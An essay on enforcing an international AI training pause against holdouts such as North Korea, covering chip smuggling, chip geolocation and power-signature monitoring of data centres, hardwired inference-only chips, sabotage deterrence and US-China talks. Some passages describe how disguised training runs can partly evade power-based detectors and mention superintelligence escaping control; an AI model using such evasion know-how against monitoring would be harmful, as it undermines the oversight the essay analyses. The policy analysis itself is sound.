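China is under an American chip embargo, so smuggling into China gives some idea of how much gets past such controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Figures for later years mostly cover one route or a few months. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. For 2026, C4ADS traced $4.6 billion worth of chips to one importer.

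A Chinese university paid $61,500 a chip in October 2026. At that price, $1 billion buys about 16,000 chips and $4.6 billion buys about 75,000. Both are more than the 14,000 chips North Korea would need. Controls that leak this much cannot guarantee that North Korea stays below that number.

Still, the comparison probably overstates North Korea's chances. Smugglers who supply China can hide chips among enormous volumes of ordinary electronics and sell them to large, well-known companies. North Korea has little legal trade to hide them in, and a dealer who supplies it risks much more than one who supplies a Chinese cloud provider.

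Better checks on exported chips could reduce smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what for, concentrating on those that governments could introduce in about a year. One way to check location is to time how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Pyongyang is only about 370 kilometres from Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning, one of the provinces from which smugglers supply North Korea. A chip would therefore have to answer a server in Shenyang much faster to show that it was still in China. A chip that stopped answering would also be a warning sign, though it might just have broken.

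### A treaty to limit training

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. People would keep access to current, safe AI applications.

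The agreement goes further than most pause proposals by restricting research as well as training. It would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The second ban addresses the weakness in any limit on scale. If someone finds a way to train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips, inspectors who count large clusters will miss it. Enforcing such a ban is harder than counting chips, since a researcher can work out a better method with a whiteboard and a small computer. Scher and colleagues rely on legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification.

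Inspectors can check a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore starts with registering every chip that could contribute to a violation, so that inspectors can then check how the owners use them. Under Plan A, a related proposal from the AI Futures Project, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters.

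AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes more intrusive inspections, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could check fine-grained rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. A company might reasonably fear that the inspectors would take its secrets home. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in older arms control.

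If the coalition included the countries that make chipmaking machines, memory and processors, its members could refuse to sell chips to a country outside it. That country would have to manage with the chips it already owned, which members could not inspect without its permission. Control of the supply chain would not guarantee that permission, and whether members could force the country to give it would depend on what punishment or coercion they could use.

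Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a deal of this kind. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. If China proved determined to race no matter what it was offered, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

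### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed what they call a hardwired pause, meant to stop frontier training for about ten years. It has three main steps:

1. Factories stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones.
3. As the new chips arrive, owners give up the old ones.

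To run a finished model, a chip only has to pass data through the model. To train one, it must also work backwards from each error to find how each parameter contributed. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training, and that designers could also make it run only approved models.

The strictest version would build the approved model's parameters permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but buyers have little reason to want them while companies replace their best models every few months. Under a pause the models would stay the same, so the chips would be a better investment. *Exstill* (2026) describes a looser design that fixes the model's architecture (the pattern of calculations it performs) but lets the owner load new parameters. This flexibility helps commercial buyers but would weaken a pause, because someone who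 had secretly trained a model with the same architecture could run it on chips that everyone considered safe.

Modern training also involves inference. Developers improve models by having them attempt many problems and training them on the attempts that worked. Inference-only chips with loadable parameters could produce the attempts, leaving less work for a small hidden stock of training chips. Chips with permanent parameters would help less, since they could produce attempts only from the old model.

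An existing model can do more without further training if it uses more compute on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that repeated attempts and longer reasoning can bring a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP up to frontier performance. The hardwired pause would therefore slow the growth of abilities but not stop it, because factories would keep making inference chips. The countries with the most chips would gain the most from this, and North Korea would gain very little.

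Until the new chips were ready, governments would have to monitor the old ones. Fithian expects registration to go well because the chips leave long paper trails. In America, a business that hides $10 million of computer equipment from the tax authorities gives up a large tax deduction. Such records are a good way to find a law-abiding company's chips, but the trail for chips smuggled to North Korea ends with the last buyer who kept honest records.

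The plan would allow some research in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and open work. According to the plan, the developers of the frozen frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them, and the pause might not last without a thorough census of existing chips.

Both designs need China to take part. Holliday said the United States could pause alone for a time, perhaps to encourage China to join, but that the ten-year plan assumes both countries participate. Fithian thought other countries could at least slow a superpower that openly refused, though this would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it.

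### Watching the data centres that inspectors know about

Once a data centre is on the register, inspectors have to tell forbidden training from permitted inference. Power use helps because chips in training calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, so the site's electricity use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that searches for this cycle in noisy power data, even if the cycle's speed drifts. The detector still worked against many attempts at disguise, and when training runs were long, it caught most of the disguised ones within a day.

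That is encouraging, because a frontier run lasts weeks or months. But some disguises worked, and they might work just as well on the fiftieth day as on the first. If each day brought an independent 50 per cent chance of detection, a seven-week run would almost certainly be caught. If instead half of the disguises were caught at once and the other half never, half of the runs would escape however long they lasted.

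Other researchers are collecting data to test such methods more widely. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 deliberately misleading recordings of an Nvidia H200's power use, each five seconds long, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A recording from one chip is much cleaner than one from the power line of a building that holds thousands, so good results on a single chip might not carry over to a whole building.

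The scale of frontier training also makes deception difficult. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone who wanted to train a model well beyond Astra would have to take hundreds of thousands of chips away from paying customers and convince inspectors that the chips were still serving those customers.

He also told Nautilus that the verification tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable. Scher made a similar admission about some methods in a talk on an early version of his treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

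### Finding the ones they do not

Measuring power at registered sites would not reveal an undeclared data centre in North Korea. Other countries would need intelligence from chip purchase records, satellite images of construction and power lines, intercepted messages, and informants to find it.

The two-year run would draw 18 megawatts, about 0.6 per cent of North Korea's average electricity output, so it would not stand out in national figures. A single new building with that much power and cooling might attract attention in satellite images. Several smaller buildings would look more like ordinary factories, and photographs alone could not show what was inside. The purchases may be the best clue, since North Korea would have to obtain 1,750 servers and many of the people who handle them would be outside the country.

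Whistleblowers are a strong safeguard in an open country. If 200 people knew about a secret training run, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so within two years would be 98 per cent. The chance would be much lower in North Korea, for which the Soviet germ-weapons programme is a rough guide. If that programme had 30,000 staff during the sixteen years it stayed hidden, there was one revealing defection in 480,000 person-years. At that rate, the chance of such a defection among 200 North Koreans working for two years would be less than one in a thousand. Most of the Soviet staff knew little about the programme as a whole, so the rate for well-informed people may be higher, but outsiders should not count on a defector.

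Five independent ways of finding a site, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would together find it 67 per cent of the time, which is more than the 56 per cent required in the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's condition. In practice the methods would not be independent, because a state that hides its purchases carefully will hide its buildings carefully too. The combined chance could then be much closer to 20 per cent than to 67.

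*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that secret training is getting harder to find. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing fast, and researchers keep publishing better ways to spread training over several sites. Nobody knows how far chips could spread before restraint became impossible, and governments might find out only after passing that point.

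### Could the pause last a decade?

Fithian, Holliday and their co-authors say that a hardwired pause could last ten years or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. That condition matters a great deal. The table starts from 100,000 chips working for five months, roughly the Astra run, and shows how many chips of the same kind would be needed to repeat it later in the same time:

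| Yearly efficiency gain | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 59,000 | 27,000 | 7,300 |
| 1.6x | 39,000 | 9,500 | 900 |
| 3x | 11,000 | 400 | 2 |

The lowest published estimate of the current gain is about 3x a year. Even at that rate, the Astra run could be repeated on two chips by the end of the decade, and a model that needed ten times Astra's compute could be trained on two chips about two years later. For the pause to last ten years, the gain would have to fall to about 1.6x a year or less, assuming inspectors could reliably find clusters of a thousand chips.

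A slowdown of that size is possible, since researchers would have far fewer training-capable chips for experiments. But the hardwired pause by itself would still let people look for training methods that need less compute, and such methods would make its hardware limits useless. MIRI's draft would limit that search by forbidding research that undermines verification, so the two designs fit together well.

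*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a related problem between two rivals, who have less time to respond to cheating the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Compute doubles every six months even while both sides pause, so a country that starts cheating later advances faster. After a two-year pause, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. Shorter warning times require more monitoring, and at some point the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the agreement.

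In the example, that point comes after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither side would gain from signing. Joint safety research that both sides can verify would extend the agreement to 25.5 months. Gan assumes these inputs rather than estimating them from data, so the direction of the changes matters more than the exact durations.

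A hardwired pause would address the cause of the problem by stopping growth in the compute that anyone could use for training. Without that growth, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months, whenever the cheating begins. But efficiency gains would speed up a cheater much as extra chips would. If efficiency kept improving at 3x a year and counted like compute, the agreement would reach its limit after about 25 months, only half a year later than in the original example. On these assumptions too, controlling chips adds little time unless efficiency research slows down.

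Existing stocks of chips are the other difficulty. If we assume a round 20 million training-capable chips worldwide, a census that found 99 per cent of them would miss 200,000. That is as many as xAI's cluster held, and fourteen times what North Korea would need for the two-year run. The missing chips would be scattered among thousands of owners, so a holdout would still have to find, buy and move them. Hidden chips would also fail over time. If 9 per cent failed each year, about 39 per cent would still work after ten years, provided their owner could keep the rest of the equipment running.

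### What North Korea and a terrorist cell could still do

Both designs make it much harder for North Korea to train a frontier model. If factories stopped making training-capable chips, smugglers would have to draw on a stock that governments had mostly registered and were withdrawing from use. North Korea would also have less to gain from a slow training run that only matched the best models from before the pause if it could download an equally good model for free. Training a model well beyond that level would take many times more chips than North Korea has any known way of getting.

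Mint concedes that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect, and adapting an existing model takes very little more compute. For example, training a large open-weight model on another 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read), with each token using 40 billion of its parameters, would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A compute limit low enough to forbid this would also forbid a great deal of ordinary university research.

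| Act | North Korea | Terrorist cell |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model beyond today's frontier | Largely blocked, while it takes many thousands of chips | Blocked |
| Train a small model, for example to guide a drone | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Run an open-weight model it can already download | Not blocked | Not blocked, if the model fits its hardware |
| Adapt that model | Not blocked | Not blocked for smaller models |
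| Download a much better open-weight model later | Blocked, if every capable developer has paused | Blocked on the same condition |

Some advocates of chip controls accept this gap. *We need a hardware moratorium now* does, and adds that nobody knows how to stop users from removing a published model's safeguards. To reach existing models, governments would have to control inference as well. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) want governments to prepare to halt dangerous deployment along with development. Such a halt could work for closed models and large data centres, but hardly for a model running on a graphics card in somebody's flat.

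The hardwired pause might eventually narrow the gap. If every new chip ran only approved models, a server smuggled into North Korea ten years from now could not run a modified one. A terrorist cell would face the same limit only if the rule also covered consumer graphics cards and laptops, and even then it could look for a working older computer.

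## Whether the major powers could make a refusing state comply

If North Korea collected the chips for a training run despite a pause, the countries that had paused would have to make it stop. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, called this compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought it was harder than deterring someone from starting, partly because a government that gives in has to do so publicly. The means available against North Korea range from sanctions to air strikes.

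### What sanctions have stopped

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and kept tightening them until December 2017. They cap its fuel imports, ban most of its exports and forbid anyone to sell it machinery or electrical equipment, including computers. North Korea's recorded exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $0.24 billion in 2018, mainly because China stopped buying.

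Kim Jong Un kept his nuclear weapons despite sanctions and continued to build missiles, some of which can probably reach the United States. Sanctions seldom change a government's mind about something it considers vital. A standard study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted 40 successes in 115 cases of sanctions up to 1990. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five as successes.

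Keeping advanced chips out of North Korea is easier than persuading Kim Jong Un to comply. No embargo could cut off everything the country needs for a bomb, because it mines its own uranium and has trained its own bomb-makers, but it cannot make advanced chips. The old processors used in its published research suggest that sanctions have kept better ones out so far, though North Korea may not have tried very hard to buy them before its hackers brought in large sums.

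Monitoring of the sanctions has weakened. From 2009 a panel of eight experts investigated breaches for the Security Council and named the ships, banks and front companies involved. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal. China abstained, the other 13 members voted in favour, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions are still in force. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a monitoring group that October, but it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

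The United States can also punish third parties. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money. The authorities in Macau froze about $25 million, and banks elsewhere dropped North Korean customers for fear of losing access to dollars. A cloud provider or chip dealer would also fear losing that access if it did business with North Korea.

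Punishing large Chinese companies is riskier. Kyle Chan points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that Beijing can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and that American data centres need many Chinese components. By September 2026 the Trump administration had held back from tougher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia.

### Sabotage, and a plan that relies on it

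Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar worm against North Korea's nuclear programme and failed, because it could not get the worm onto the key machines, which were isolated. A secret training cluster would probably be just as isolated. Sabotage would be easier if the servers were smuggled in, because an intelligence service that found the dealer could tamper with them before they crossed the border.

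The best-known plan to restrain AI through sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. As Delaney restates the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, so they will stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even strikes on its chips and power supply. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because a large AI project is fairly easy to sabotage.

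"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter rivals from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. For terrorists and other rogue actors, it proposes non-proliferation instead, which means tracking advanced chips much as governments track enriched uranium, guarding the weights of powerful models and building safeguards into the models themselves. The paper argues that the United States and China share an interest in this, as the great powers did in keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. North Korea fits awkwardly into the plan. It is a state with something to lose, so threats could deter it, but the sabotage threat is aimed at bids for superintelligence, and a slow training run that only matched an old model would not be one.

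In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticized the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, they argued, while under MAIM a state has to attack first, in peacetime, based on a guess about how advanced a rival's software is, and the fear of being too late would push it to act early. The forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted that states could see enough of each other's progress, or count on sabotage to do more than delay it. David Abecassis of MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, was more sympathetic to MAIM but wanted a clearer red line that other states could check.

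Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that rivals can make vague red lines clearer by talking and by escalating in steps, that a project with so many people and such large data centres is hard to hide, and that the alternatives are worse. This is a reasonable answer for the United States and China, but it does not apply to North Korea, where 14,000 chips in a few ordinary buildings would be enough for a slow training run and few insiders could talk to a foreigner. Stopping North Korea would have to depend mainly on controlling its access to chips.

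In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urges the US government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from reaching AGI first. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, replied that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers.

### Why Iran is a poor guide

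Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in three countries, none of which had a nuclear weapon. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and, in 2007, a Syrian one that American officials said North Korea had helped to build. In June 2025 American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites, after Israel had spent more than a week attacking Iran's air defences and commanders. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days.

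North Korea may have about 50 nuclear weapons. A September 2022 law permits their use if an attack on its leadership or on important strategic sites has begun or seems imminent, and Kim Jong Un could decide that a military data centre is such a site. He could also retaliate without nuclear weapons. RAND estimated in 2020 that North Korean artillery could kill or injure about 200,000 people in South Korea in an hour, in the worst of the cases it examined. North Korea also has defence treaties with China (signed in 1961) and Russia (2024).

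The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor site in 1994, when the country had at most one or two bombs. The American commander in South Korea thought a war could kill a million people. The Clinton administration negotiated the plutonium freeze instead.

If a strike on a data centre had, say, a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that killed a million people, the expected death toll would be 10,000. The strike would be worth carrying out only if it were expected to save more lives than that. It would not save that many if it only stopped North Korea from training a model as good as one it could already download. North Korean leaders can make the same calculation, so they would find a threat to strike hard to believe.

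The calculation would come out differently if the holdout were close to building a superintelligence that might escape control, because waiting could then lead to far more than 10,000 deaths. This makes MAIM both more plausible and more frightening between great powers.

Bombing also works less well against AI than against a reactor. If North Korea had split its chips equally among fourteen buildings, destroying seven would double the time left in the training run. Once the run had finished, a copy of the weights on a few disks would survive the loss of every building. North Korea could also retaliate against the attacker's own data centres, which are large and easy to find. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

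### Terrorist groups and their hosts

Terrorist groups seldom own anything like a data centre, so governments would depend on the informants, surveillance and arrests they already use. In August 2024, after a tip from American intelligence, Austrian police arrested a teenager suspected of planning to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna. Such methods target plots regardless of the tools involved, and would be no weaker under a pause. They are much less reliable against someone who acts alone and tells nobody.

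When a group depends on a government, other states can put pressure on that government. Sudan expelled Osama bin Laden in 1996 under American and Saudi pressure, and he moved al-Qaeda to Afghanistan. The Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 to make them hand him over, but they still had not done so when the United States attacked in October 2001. The Taliban had little to lose and were more loyal to him than Sudan had been.

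A group that governs its own territory is even harder to coerce. The United States bombed the Houthis for about seven weeks in the spring of 2025, then accepted a truce over attacks on American ships. The Houthis kept their territory. The cell that used Claude to write missile guidance software was working in northern Yemen some months later, so neither bombing nor sanctions had kept it from getting an account with an American company.

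### Why the holdout problem leads back to China

North Korea gets almost everything a training run would need from or through its two patrons, China and Russia. China accounts for well over 90 per cent of its recorded trade and sends it crude oil through a pipeline. North Korea's internet connections run through a Chinese company and, since 2017, a Russian one. Many of its IT workers live in the two countries, and its known chip purchases have gone through Chinese traders.

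The problem of holdouts is a reason for the major powers to coordinate. Chinese customs officers could close most of the border between China and North Korea, which American export controls and bombers cannot do. If the United States rejects any agreement with China because North Korea would ignore it, the United States gives up the best way to keep chips from North Korea.

Chinese enforcement would not have to be perfect. At the price the blacklisted Chinese university paid, the 14,000 chips for the two-year run would cost $0.9 billion. If officials seized a share of the chips on the way, North Korea would have to buy more to end up with the same number:

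| Share seized | Chips North Korea must buy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,000 | $0.9 billion |
| Half | 28,000 | $1.7 billion |
| Three quarters | 56,000 | $3.4 billion |
| Nine tenths | 140,000 | $8.6 billion |

Seizing three quarters of the goods would cost North Korea about all the money it can still have from the Binance theft, before it paid for any buildings. Seizures would probably hurt it more than the table suggests, because investigators could question the dealer behind each one. But seizing that much at that border is possible only if the Chinese government wants it done.

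China has often held back from putting pressure on North Korea. It voted for every round of sanctions up to 2017, and the collapse in North Korea's exports shows how much it can do when it chooses. But it relaxed enforcement in 2018, once Trump and Kim had begun to negotiate. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions over missile tests, and Russia has since relied on North Korean shells and soldiers. China fears that the fall of North Korea's government would bring refugees, and perhaps American troops, to its border. When Xi Jinping received Kim in September 2025, the official accounts left out denuclearisation, which China had long listed among its aims.

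Both countries have protected North Korea from punishment for building a bomb, but they may not be willing to give it AI chips. The bomb mainly threatens America and its allies, while North Korea could also use a powerful model to rob Chinese banks. China's spy chief also warned in September that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). An American official told the paper that this reflected private thinking inside Xi's government.

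An agreement could also make China answerable for leaks by requiring it to account for its chips. If 14,000 were missing, China would be responsible for them whether or not anyone found them in North Korea. The audit would have to be very accurate, because if China declared two million chips (an assumed figure), 14,000 would be only 0.7 per cent of them.

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy published a harsher view, that China wants arms control on AI because it intends to cheat. On this view, American companies would mostly obey the rules because courts enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The argument draws on German evasion of the Versailles treaty and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. It is a strong argument against an agreement based on trust, but a case against one with inspections would also need evidence that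 the cheating would go unnoticed for long enough to matter.

Russia is a smaller problem for chips because it has few to supply, but it could still shelter a North Korean project or carry its internet traffic. China alone could therefore cut off most, but not quite all, of the outside support for such a project.

### What arms control negotiators expect

Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a 2024 report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, has asked people who negotiated earlier arms agreements whether an agreement with China is likely. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, discussed the results in 2026 with Shapira, the host of *Doom Debates*, who described the interviewees as the top arms control negotiators. The founders' analysis takes its title from its main finding, "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". That forecast assumes things go on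 as they are.

Jeremie Harris named two obstacles to a treaty. The Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, and the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist yet. He expects governments to act only after an AI disaster that kills people, such as a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He expects that Trump would then deal with Xi directly, and he and his brother want the means of enforcement to be ready by then.

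The first obstacle, Senate approval, is smaller than it sounds because the United States can make international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for treaties. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles by ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make a political commitment alone, but a successor can drop it just as easily. The second obstacle, verification, is more serious and would remain even after a disaster. If the two leaders agreed to stop in the middle of a crisis with no way to check on each other, each would have good reason to suspect the other.

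The negotiators' pessimism is worth taking seriously because they know how earlier agreements came about. But none of them has seen two governments negotiate after an AI disaster, which is the situation the Harris brothers are preparing for, so their experience is more relevant to the present.

Policy exercises give weaker evidence about such situations. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the parts of governments and AI companies through several years of imagined AI progress. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games. International agreements emerged repeatedly, and so did doubts about whether they would hold. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically, which fits the idea that a shock makes a deal more likely. But the players were not risking their own countries, and the findings are the organisers' impressions,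 not experimental results.

### Where the governments stand

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in the spring of 2026 to begin talks on AI safety. Little had come of this by mid-September, when the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate and that senior officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce a deal. The two sides then discussed AI alongside trade. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive. After Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

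However, Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of AI policy, said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with the dangers (The Korea Times, *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, 2026).

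The latest round took place in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to produce a direct channel for reporting serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

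This is more than the two governments had a year earlier, but none of these points limits training or commits China to keep chips from anyone. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Trump told the other leaders at the summit in Shenzhen on the same day, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation". The dispute over American chip controls also continued. The two men were expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

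Beijing's position is unclear. Its foreign ministry talks about global governance and dismisses American warnings as fearmongering. Mint's *US and China agree AI needs guardrails. Their ideas are very different* cites people familiar with a private meeting who say that Wang Huning, one of the party's most senior figures, seemed to accept that the two countries should discuss guardrails. Chinese officials also wanted to know whether talks might loosen American limits on technology sales.

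That interest in chips has stopped talks before. The magazine article *MAD problem* reports that when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*, describes a deep suspicion in China that any talk of restraint is a trap to slow the country down. American export controls make that suspicion understandable, but the prospect of having them lifted is also the main reason China might be willing to make concessions.

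A limit on AI chips needs South Korea's help, because two of the three companies that make the high-bandwidth memory used in them are South Korean. Its government has a reason to oppose a pause, since it set out in 2025 to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. It has even more reason to oppose a strike on North Korea, because South Korea would bear the worst of any retaliation.

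Washington think tanks disagree about what the United States should ask for. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to deal openly with the risk of losing control of AI, but did not expect them to produce a treaty. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talks without a binding agreement, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped in a crisis but did not limit any weapons. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* favours targeted talks and maximum pressure together.

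Another obstacle is that, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and the American system is voluntary and incomplete. The paper predicts that a flexible set of arrangements, rather than a single treaty, will emerge over at least one or two years.

Some American officials reportedly want a two-year lead over China before they negotiate. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, puts the present lead at about six months (*Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). If China advanced at half the American speed, the lead would grow by half a month every month, so reaching a two-year lead would take three years. At three quarters of the American speed, it would take six years.

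A bigger lead would give the United States more to bargain with and more time to react if China cheated, but it might also make China less willing to agree. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. During those three to six years, the training that an agreement was meant to limit would also continue, and the number of chips a holdout needs would keep falling. If training became three times as efficient each year, the lowest published estimate of the current rate, waiting three years would cut that number by a factor of 27. Waiting for the lead could therefore make the agreement much less effective against North Korea.

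### The danger of enforcement that works

Some opponents of a pause worry more about enforcement succeeding than about it failing. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the MIRI papers) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause with no end would need increasingly strict enforcement, because as training gets cheaper, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller projects in every country. An authority able to do that would need something like the powers of a world government, and it might be impossible to remove. Nora Belrose made a similar point in the same debate in 2023.

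The economist Bryan Caplan explained in 2008 why a tyrannical world government might last. Past dictatorships had free neighbours, whose example unsettled the dictators' subjects and whose armies sometimes defeated the dictators, but a world government would have no neighbours.

One reply is that a limit on training need not involve watching ordinary people, because it applies to a rare kind of chip that is made in a few factories and mostly installed in large buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in more than 180 countries without governing them. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each would keep its own army and courts and would want to stop the other from taking control of the inspectors.

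Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence could also lead to tyranny, because the few people in command of it could escape every domestic check on their power. Anyone who opposes a pause for fear of tyranny should weigh that risk too.

These replies hold for some years but not indefinitely. If efficiency triples every year, a thousand chips could repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra after a little over four years. Inspectors can probably look for clusters of that size without intruding on private life. Later they would have to look for a few machines in a university laboratory, and eventually for a single computer in someone's home. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme form of such monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he imagined a world in which mass destruction is easy to cause and everyone must wear a device that records what they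 do in order to prevent it.

Governments could slow this down by banning research into more efficient training, as MIRI proposes. That would extend the period in which inspectors need to watch only data centres, but it would restrict what people may study and publish, so part of Barnett's objection applies from the first day. A pause that expires unless each country votes to renew it would be safer. Barnett would answer, with some justification, that governments tend to renew temporary bans, but a legislature that must vote every two or three years has regular chances to end the pause.

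How much power enforcement requires also depends on the holdout. Keeping thousands of chips out of North Korea mostly takes work by customs officers, chip makers and banks. Stopping a terrorist cell from running a model it has already downloaded would mean searching private computers everywhere, and a government that tried this would do much of the harm that Barnett and Belrose fear.
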